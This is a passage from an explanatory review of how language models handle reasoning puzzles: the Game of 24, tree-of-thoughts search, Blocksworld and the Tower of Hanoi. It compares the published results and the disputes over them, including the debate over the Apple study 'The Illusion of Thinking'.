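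The differences between tasks may last longer than the totals. Compared with GPT-4o, o3-mini gained most on counting, planning and arithmetic. Both models scored 54.0% on judging causes, and o3-mini did worse on sarcasm and on choosing the funniest cartoon caption. In 2022, a chain of thought had likewise helped Flan-PaLM count objects but made it worse at choosing a funny misspelling.

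## The Game of 24: prompts that search over several lines of reasoning

In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. The solver has to choose each step, and most choices don't lead to 24, whereas in a coin-flip puzzle the next step is always obvious, so a model that makes no mistakes will reach the answer.

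A solution takes three steps, each of which replaces two numbers with one. The four starting numbers form six pairs, and each pair has up to six results, because order matters in subtraction and division. That gives 36 possible first steps, each followed by 18 possible second steps and then 6 possible third steps, or 3,888 lines of reasoning in all. A short program can check them all in a fraction of a second, but a model that writes three equations and an answer tries only one.

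For 4, 9, 10 and 13, only 7 of the 36 possible first steps can lead to 24. Starting with 4 + 9 = 13, for example, leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A model could in principle notice this and write that it is starting again, but the demonstrations that researchers used in 2023 went straight to a solution, so a model that imitated them could not recover from a bad first step.

### Voting over many chains

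One remedy is to sample more than one chain. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced such a method, self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022):

1. Give the model a prompt with chain-of-thought demonstrations.
2. Sample many continuations (they used 40), with some randomness in the choice of tokens so that the chains differ.
3. Ignore the reasoning and return the most common final answer.

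If a<sub>i</sub> is the answer of chain i, and the bracket below counts as 1 when the two answers match and 0 otherwise, the method returns:

arg max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> [a<sub>i</sub> = a]

Voting works when correct chains reach the same answer and wrong chains reach many different ones. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over ten wrong answers. A single chain is usually wrong, but a vote among 40 chains is almost always right. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, voting raised PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gains were smaller on puzzles from the first chain-of-thought experiments, from 65.8% to 70.8% on the puzzles with four-word names and from 88.2% to 91.2% on the coin puzzles with four people.

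Voting works poorly for the Game of 24. The right answer wins only if it is more common than any single wrong one, which is unlikely when few chains succeed. Correct chains may also split the vote, because the answer is an expression that can be written in different ways. Wang and colleagues limit the method to problems with a fixed set of possible answers.

### Searching a tree

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, had the model choose between steps before it reached an answer. A "thought" is a piece of text that advances the solution, and in this game it is one equation with the numbers that remain. An ordinary program calls the model repeatedly and stores the results:

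1. Start from the four numbers.
2. For each set of remaining numbers still in play, ask the model to propose several next equations.
3. Ask the model to rate each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", according to whether it can still reach 24. Do this three times per result.
4. Keep the b best results and drop the rest.
5. Repeat from the second step until the model has written three equations, then ask for the full expression.

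The model rates the remaining numbers by looking ahead briefly and judging whether they are too small or too large to reach 24. From 5, 5 and 14, it can quickly find 5 + 5 + 14 = 24, while 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The table shows part of a tree worked out by hand, with invented but plausible ratings. It keeps at most two results per step and drops any rated impossible.

| Step | Equation | Numbers left | Rating | Kept |
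|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Impossible | No |
| 1 | 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | Maybe | Yes |
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Maybe | Yes |
| 2, from 10, 13, 36 | 36 − 13 = 23 | 10, 23 | Impossible | No |
| 2, from 6, 9, 13 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | Impossible | No |
| 2, from 6, 9, 13 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | Sure | Yes |
| 3 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 | Solved | |

The rating for 4 × 9 = 36 was too high, since 10, 13 and 36 cannot make 24. The error did no harm because the search had also kept 10 − 4 = 6.

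This version uses breadth-first search, which advances several lines of reasoning at once. For longer puzzles, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search, which follows the most promising line until the model rates it hopeless, then goes back one step and tries the next option.

### What the tree added

Yao and colleagues took 1,362 games from a website that ranks them by how long people take to solve them, and tested GPT-4 on the games ranked 901 to 1,000, which are fairly hard. The direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts each contained five demonstrations.

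| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Self-consistency with 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Direct answering with up to 10 corrections | 27% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, keeping 1 result per step | 45% |
| Tree, keeping 5 results per step | 74% |

About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation.

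The famous comparison of 4% for one chain with 74% for the tree is unfair because the tree generates far more text. The best-of-100 results are a fairer comparison. They count a game as solved if any of the 100 attempts is right, and 100 chains took about 6,700 generated tokens per game, compared with 5,500 for the tree. The 100 chains solved 49% of the games, so repeated attempts can make up 45 of the 70 points, provided something picks out the correct attempt. The tree's remaining lead of 25 points is still substantial. If all the games had been equally hard, 100 chains with a 4% chance each would have solved 98% of them. They solved only half as many, so there were many games that GPT-4 almost never solved in one attempt, and the tree solved at least 25 games that the 100 chains did not.

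The cost is less clear. Yao and colleagues report $0.74 per game for the tree and $0.47 for 100 chains, even though the tree generated fewer tokens. At the rates implied by their other figures, the tree's tokens would have cost about half the reported amount.

The 45% for a tree that keeps one result is the most surprising number in the table. Like a chain, this search cannot go back, so its advantage must come from comparing several possible steps before committing to one. The ability to recover from a mistake therefore accounts for only part of the tree's success.

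Backtracking mattered more in small crosswords, with five words across and five down. With depth-first search, GPT-4 got 60% of the words right, compared with 15.6% with a chain of thought and 20% when the search could not backtrack. The model's ratings were a weak point. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete word, for a misspelling of "agenda", and sometimes abandoned a correct grid. When Yao and colleagues stopped the search from dropping lines of reasoning that the model rated hopeless, it found the solution to three puzzles that the normal version missed, but it did worse overall.

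Later scores for the tree vary widely. *Adaptive Graph of Thoughts* (2025) cites a rerun in which GPT-4 solved 41% of 100 randomly chosen games, and *TSLM* (2026) reports only 17.0%, no better than its simple chains. The 74% therefore applies to one model with one carefully built set of prompts, and other versions may do much worse.

### Graphs and a trained search

Graph of thoughts, a 2023 extension by Maciej Besta and colleagues, also lets the model merge separate lines of reasoning. Merging could help with a task such as combining documents, but it is less obviously useful in the Game of 24, because two partial solutions to the same game use the same four numbers and cannot simply be joined.

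Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything of Thoughts*, moved most of the search out of the language model. They trained a small neural network, with about a million weights, on 1,225 games. The network estimates how promising a set of numbers is and which step to try next. It guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated attempts and learns from their results. In each simulation, the search picks the step a from state s that maximises:

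Q(s, a) + w P(s, a) √(N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)))

Q is the step's estimated value from the attempts so far, and P is the probability the network assigns to it. N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the step, so rarely tried steps get a bonus, scaled by w. The best line of reasoning then goes into GPT-4's prompt as text. If GPT-4 finds an error in it, the search resumes from just before the error with more simulations.

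The table gives results on 137 other games of all difficulties.

| Method | Solved with GPT-4 | Calls to GPT-4 per game |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 4.4% | 1 |
| Graph of thoughts | 10.9% | 7 |
| Tree of thoughts, keeping 3 results | 60.6% | 39.8 |
| Trained search without a language model | 62.8% | 0 |
| Trained search with 1 revision | 74.5% | 1.4 |
| Trained search with up to 3 revisions | 85.4% | 1.8 |

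The trained search alone did slightly better than GPT-4 with a tree search. Adding GPT-4 to the trained search raised the score by up to 23 points, although some of that gain may come from the extra simulations run after each reported error. The weaker GPT-3.5 reached 90.5% with three revisions, so the quality of the language model evidently mattered little. The result is therefore weak evidence about prompting, because the system's knowledge of the game came largely from training on more than a thousand examples of it.

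### Credit between the model and the search program

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) make a similar complaint about the original tree in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that the "tree" is only a way to generate varied prompts, which the researchers designed for each problem. Any guarantee of a correct answer comes from an outside check, which is trivial to program for the Game of 24. They think language models should propose ideas and reliable programs should check them.

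*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), by three of the same researchers, tested this on the games Yao and colleagues had used. GPT-4 proposed a solution, criticised it and tried again, for up to 15 rounds, and its score fell from 5% to 3%. When a program did the checking instead, the score rose to 36%, or 38% if the program also reported the value of the wrong expression. Asking the same question up to 25 times without feedback, and letting the program pick out a correct answer, gave 42%.

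GPT-4 classified 87% of finished expressions correctly, but it accepted 10.4% of the wrong ones and rejected 20.7% of the right ones. At those rates, if only 5 proposals in 100 are right, it accepts about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) found that tree search needed a judge with at least 90% accuracy to improve much on ranking finished answers.

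These results are strong evidence against self-criticism of finished answers, but weaker evidence against the tree. The algorithm of Yao and colleagues uses GPT-4's own ratings to choose which lines to keep, and no outside program checks them during the search. But the ratings don't have to be right every time, because the search keeps several lines. The tree solved 74% of games with GPT-4 and 19% with GPT-3.5. It solved 64% when GPT-4 made the proposals and GPT-3.5 rated them, and 31% when the models swapped roles, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings.

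Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be reasoning in a principled way. This is a fair point about a single token, but the theorems on written steps show that it does not apply to a long chain of steps.

*Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) seems to describe the method most accurately. The program controls the overall strategy and stores the tree, while the model proposes and rates individual steps. The combined system comes closer than GPT-4 alone to Nwadike and colleagues' strict definition of reasoning, because the program uses earlier results to determine what to pursue and when to stop. GPT-4's judgements about the numbers keep the search short.

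However, this game makes the program's part look easy. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) calculates that a classical search method could skip 88.2% of the states in an average game.

### Search inside a single chain

Reasoning models can do for themselves much of what the program did for GPT-4. Within one chain of thought, they can try 4 + 9, find that it fails and return to the original numbers. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) had already tried to get ordinary models to do this with examples that included a written search.

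Early reasoning models were better at the game but far from reliable. *Large Language Models in Numberland* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 solved 73% of an easier set of games and 27% of a harder one. Its arithmetic was sound, but it often gave up and wrongly stated that no solution existed. Some newer models had the opposite problem and kept searching until they crashed or gave up. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, tested three more models in June 2025, without letting them run code:

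| Model | Easier games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 65% |
| o3 | 85% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 62% | 32% |

Each prompt contained 25 games, which probably lowered the scores, and the games were different from those Yao and colleagues used, so the scores don't show whether these models beat GPT-4 with tree search. Rahman and Mishra conclude that the models mostly recall and carry out known procedures, but a model limited to recall would be unlikely to solve 65% of the harder games. The scores are also a year and a half old. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose steeply over roughly the same period, so leading models of late 2026 very likely solve most Game of 24 puzzles unaided.

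There is also more direct evidence that such models search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed search trees from the moves that models considered in their chains of thought while playing a different game. Models with larger trees tended to win more. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, also searched more and won more at its high effort setting than at medium, with the same weights. However, the higher setting lengthens all of the model's reasoning, so the extra wins may not all come from searching more.

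Researchers are still improving tree searches that run outside the model. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reaches 81% on the Game of 24 with about 15,300 tokens. *Tree-of-Experience* (2026) stores lessons from earlier games and raises the tree's score by 20.4 points to 85.3%. Both gains are over an ordinary tree, so it is unclear whether either method would help a strong reasoning model. *TSLM* instead trains the model to do the search itself. On a maze-like grid puzzle, its accuracy fell only from 100% to 91.5% when the grid grew from 10 × 10 to 20 × 20, while tree of thoughts fell from 95.0% to 42.7%.

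External search can help more on larger puzzles. Countdown generalises the game to allow more numbers and any target. According to *ChainSearch* (2026), the upper limit on the number of states is over 5,400 times as high for six numbers as for four. The limit for six is about 25 million states, which is far too many for a model to write out but manageable for an ordinary program.

The model can write that program itself. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) asked language models for code that generates the possible steps and recognises a solution, then ran an ordinary search with it. This solved every puzzle in their four test sets, including the Game of 24, with only a few model calls in total, whereas a tree of thoughts needs dozens of calls for a single game.

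## Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi: whether a demonstrated procedure carries over to larger puzzles

Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi can each be solved by a simple procedure that works for three pieces or for twenty, unlike the Game of 24, which requires a search. Researchers have therefore used these two puzzles to test whether a model given a procedure in its prompt can apply it to larger cases or only imitates the demonstrations.

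In Blocksworld, lettered blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and the solver must rearrange them into given stacks. The solver can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Putting every block on the table and then building the stacks from the bottom up always works, and the resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

GPT-4 solved about 34% of the Blocksworld puzzles in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). Adding a demonstration did not help, since the model solved 206 puzzles with it and 210 without it.

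### Prompts from general to narrow

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, asked whether demonstrations with written reasoning would do better, and how closely they had to match the puzzle. They compared prompts of decreasing generality:

- The request "Let's think step by step" suits any puzzle.
- A "progression proof" suits any planning puzzle. Before each action it describes the current position and explains why the action is allowed, and afterwards it describes the new position.
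- The unstack-and-rebuild recipe suits any Blocksworld puzzle.
- A stacking prompt suits only puzzles in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- An even narrower version suits only stacks in alphabetical order.

They tried each prompt on the puzzles it was meant for, then compared all but the narrowest prompt on the same 261 single-stack puzzles. These are very easy, since the solver only has to find the bottom block in the goal and add the others in the order given. The stacking demonstrations had two or three blocks, and the test puzzles had up to 20.

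| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| Request to reason | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| General demonstrations, no reasoning | 6.1% | 13.7% | 16.4% |
| Progression proof | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| Unstack and rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Single-stack demonstrations, no reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Single-stack demonstrations with reasoning | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

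The two prompts that demonstrate a method helped a great deal, while the progression proof, which contains correct reasoning about each action but no method for choosing the next one, hardly helped. Stechly and colleagues stress that no other prompt in this comparison comes near the improvement from the narrowest one. But in their results, the general recipe gave GPT-4 most of the same gain, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the narrow prompt. These results may overstate how well the recipe works, though, because the puzzles require no unstacking. On the full range of Blocksworld puzzles, written reasoning brought no meaningful improvement.

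Accuracy also dropped steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew, and the gains disappeared beyond a handful of blocks. Taking a majority vote over five chains did not help, because the model produced five different plans for most puzzles.

### Copying a pattern or learning a procedure

Stechly and colleagues argue that the models matched surface features of the demonstrations without learning the procedure. A solver that had learned to add the next block named in the goal would have little trouble adding a tenth block if it could add a third.

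They found the same decline on longer versions of the letter puzzle. With a chain of thought, GPT-4-Turbo's answers to long lists tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. The prompt had apparently taught the model more about what an answer looks like than about how to build one. Small changes to the task also lowered accuracy, which was 51% when the model had to join last letters but 27% when it had to join last vowels.

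Stechly and colleagues' most direct argument comes from arithmetic expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a single digit and only 118 different one-step calculations can occur. All five models they tested solved all 118, yet GPT-4-Turbo failed on long expressions. They conclude that the failures cannot come from small errors piling up, since the individual steps contain no errors.

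That conclusion is too strong. A one-step sum is easier on its own than inside a long expression, where the model must also find the innermost bracket and copy the rest correctly. A model can get every isolated sum right and still make occasional mistakes in long expressions.

The coin-flip puzzle is an exception to the general decline. With Wei and colleagues' demonstrations, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes with up to four people, and its accuracy stayed above 90% until there were 31. So a demonstrated procedure can carry over to much larger puzzles, at least when each step is as simple as counting.

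### Small models trained on letter puzzles

Large models have read so much text that nobody can be sure which puzzles are new to them. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle applies two operations in a row to a short string of letters. "Replace" changes every letter to the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. The model writes the string after each operation, and the first of these two strings is its chain of thought.

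On the combinations they had seen in training, the models got every chain right. In one test, models trained on replace–replace, replace–shift and shift–replace had to do shift–shift. They wrote the correct intermediate string every time but got the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models fell back on the most similar combination from training. Given ABCD, for example, a model would correctly write BCDA, then replace the letters instead of shifting them again.

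The opposite mismatch also occurred. Replace and shift give the same result in either order; for example, ABCD becomes OPQN. Models that had seen only one order and had to use the other always gave the right answer but the wrong intermediate string, evidently because they repeated the order they knew.

Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings could not handle three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought works on puzzles close to the training data and becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond it. They support this with a theorem:

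test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Loss measures how wrong the output is, and B is its largest possible value. Δ is the distance, from 0 to 1, between the training and test puzzles, and n is the number of training examples. The inequality holds with probability 1 − δ. It guarantees good results when the test puzzles resemble the training puzzles, but it gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it does not predict bad results when they differ. Once Δ exceeds one half, that limit is higher than B and no longer constrains the loss.

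The experiments are sound, but their bearing on large models is uncertain. Three combinations of two operations give a model little basis for learning to combine them freely, while a large model has been trained on countless procedures put together in different ways. In the hardest test, the shift operation was absent from the training data, so the model had no way to learn what it did, whereas a large model can use an explanation in its prompt. The models also learned previously unseen combinations quickly once these made up about 0.015% of the training data, so they must already have been close to having the missing ability.

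Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same puzzles. But fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model rigid, so this is weak evidence about prompting. They acknowledge that artificial strings lack the richness of language, and that the distance Δ is hard to measure for commercial models because their training data is hidden. Other small models have generalised better. For example, the transformers that He and colleagues trained to track rotations worked at every length up to 128.

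### Four puzzles that grow

A larger dispute began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, one moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target, then the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which makes 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 in total. For three disks:

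| Move | In binary | Disk moved | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 011 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | |
| 4 | 100 | 3 | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 111 | 1 | | | 3, 2, 1 |

The binary column gives a shortcut, since the position of the rightmost 1, counted from the right, is the number of the disk to move. Adding disks makes the solution very long, but no single decision gets much harder, unlike in puzzles where the number of possibilities grows.

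Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, combined this puzzle with three others:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty square | (n + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present | 11 crossings for three pairs |
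| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Grows roughly in proportion to n |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair differ mainly in whether they reason at length. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program checked every move.

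On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

The models at first produced more reasoning as the puzzles grew. Near the point of failure they unexpectedly produced less, although they were mostly far below their token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

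In a further test, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. The model failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping, but that comparison is weaker. The Hanoi algorithm determines every move, whereas the Checker Jumping algorithm tries every legal move and backs up after a dead end, so the model still had to search.

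Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack problem-solving skills that generalise, and that current methods may be meeting fundamental barriers.

### How small errors add up

Much of the dispute is about how errors accumulate over many moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes N moves without an error with probability p<sup>N</sup>. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of finishing without an error.

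| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | About 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves 90% of puzzles at one size would solve about 81% with one more disk, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. Accuracy should therefore collapse suddenly even if the model follows the right procedure throughout and is equally reliable at every move.

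A constant error rate per move does not fit all the results. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. If half of all runs failed by those points at a constant rate, the models would complete the 31 moves needed for five disks only 58–81% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks. With 12 disks it sometimes failed before move 50, although it made more than 100 correct moves with ten. The risk of an error on each move therefore seems to depend on the size of the puzzle or the length of the text.

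*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates these two possibilities by keeping the puzzle at ten disks and varying only how many of the opening moves the model must write. The prompt supplies the binary rule, and random labels on the disks prevent the model from reciting a familiar solution. Accuracy still collapsed when the model had to write many moves, so the length of the output is enough to cause the failure.

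In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (deciding what to do) from execution (doing it). To remove the need for planning, they gave the model a list of words, each with a number, and then one word per turn. The model only had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake when it answered without written reasoning.

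Their formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy this rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. Improvements that look negligible on short tasks can therefore make a model capable of much longer ones.

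Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per turn fell during a run. It fell somewhat even when they replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, so the length of the text itself lowers accuracy. It fell further when they inserted mistakes, as if the model were imitating its own errors. Imitation cannot explain the first wrong move in the Tower of Hanoi, because there are no earlier mistakes to imitate, but length can. The effect of length also weakens the argument from the 118 one-step sums, since a model may get a step wrong in a long calculation even if it always gets that step right in isolation.

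Reasoning models did not imitate their own mistakes and could carry out many more steps. In a single turn, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100 steps, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to the Apple study, attributes the failures to the design of the experiments. The AI model Claude Opus wrote much of this short comment.

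One of Lawsen's objections is that the models ran out of tokens. A move takes about 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 leaves enough for the full list of moves with 12 disks but not with 13. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures on large puzzles, but not wrong moves early in the list, since a model that merely stopped would leave a correct but incomplete solution.

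Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection that models fail mainly because they run out of room to write their answers. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still failed on puzzles with about eight or more disks, so a shortage of room was not the main cause. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with four or more disks, often moving the same disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

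Lawsen reports that on large puzzles, models tended to go straight to the list of moves without writing out the positions in between. This would shorten the reasoning, which may help explain the falling effort. It would also remove the main benefit of a chain of thought, because without intermediate results the model has to reconstruct the current position from everything before it. This explanation for the failures is untested, but it is at least as plausible as a general limit on reasoning.

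The objection about River Crossing is correct. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, and the original study counted the models' answers to these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases and replied that most models had already failed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

That failure was not universal, however. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings, and it easily handled those with a boat for two. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time (197 crossings for 100 pairs), and everyone stays with their own agent. The model had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work, so difficulty here depended more on how many sequences work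 than on how long the solution is.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one demonstrates little understanding. Both points are fair. The models evidently knew the procedure, which is why having it in the prompt did not help them. But knowing it, and even being able to write it as a program, did not enable them to carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves. A program is the better answer for practical purposes, but asking for one changes the task if the question is what a written chain of thought can do.

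Lawsen also points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one that may be longer. The grader accepted any valid solution. The revised paper prints the prompt without that requirement.

The criticism therefore does not refute the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi or the finding that the algorithm did not help there. The drop in effort is a sound observation about models of early 2025, but its cause is uncertain. The results for River Crossing hold only for five pairs or fewer and do not extend to every reasoning model of that year. The replies weaken the claim of a fundamental barrier the most.

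### A million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a weaker model could get much further if each prompt asked for a single move. Their system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without long reasoning. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt.

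To deal with occasional errors, the system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)<sup>k</sup>)

With 99.9% accuracy per move and a required lead of three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion. Over a million moves, the chance of at least one error is about 0.1%. Without voting, the same model would almost certainly make an error.

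The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a few positions were unusually troublesome, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. The system therefore also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of confusion.

The error rate per move stayed nearly the same as the number of disks grew, so the collapse in the Apple study must come mostly from writing the whole sequence of moves in one response. The strategy in the prompt probably mattered too. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided the puzzle into short requests, with a stronger model, but they reused prompts that gave the rules but no strategy.

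In this system, a program passes the positions along and counts the votes. The result shows that a small model can follow a written procedure very reliably when it does not have to read its own long history, but not that one prompt and one chain of thought could solve the puzzle.

### Planning puzzles with newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Apple study's approach with nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Sudoku. The models tested included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50 percentage points.

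Utsho and colleagues argue that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so an abrupt drop points to pattern matching. This does not follow for the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move also produces an abrupt drop. Their description of the puzzle includes the formula for this growth in moves.

Results on Blocksworld have changed far more. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, some with plans of more than 1,000 steps. A common earlier test used at most five blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked each plan. A second version replaced all the names with random strings, so that no word revealed what the puzzle was about.

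| Solver | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best specialised planning program | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from 2026, solved 245 of 360 planning puzzles of eight kinds. The planning programs had 30 minutes per puzzle, and the best of them solved 234. The model still did worse than that program on some kinds, such as Sokoban, in which the solver pushes boxes around a grid. It solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban puzzles, and the program solved 22.

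These results make it hard to argue that language models cannot apply a procedure to puzzles much larger than their examples. The two solved examples in the prompt came from other kinds of puzzle and showed nothing about stacking blocks. In their written reasoning, the Gemini models often put all the blocks on the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had demonstrated the same procedure to GPT-4, with little success beyond a few blocks.

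The newer models presumably learned the procedure in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly recognised Blocksworld even when every name was random. But the puzzles were new, so it could not have recalled the plans and had to apply the procedure correctly over long sequences of moves. It also did nearly as well with random names on four kinds of puzzle that it never recognised, solving at most four fewer of each kind. The success is less informative about whether models can learn a procedure from demonstrations, because these models no longer needed any.

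To achieve this, the models need large clusters of specialised chips, while the planning programs often finish within seconds on one processor. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan. They write that the specialised programs still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

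## Zebra puzzles and Sudoku: accuracy as the number of possibilities grows

In a zebra puzzle, several people live in a row of houses, each with a different name, drink, hobby and so on, and the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives where. The name comes from a 1962 puzzle that asked who owns the zebra. Larger zebra puzzles have more possible solutions to consider, but the correct one stays short. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, each added disk makes the solution longer, though each move stays easy.

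### Three houses and six clues

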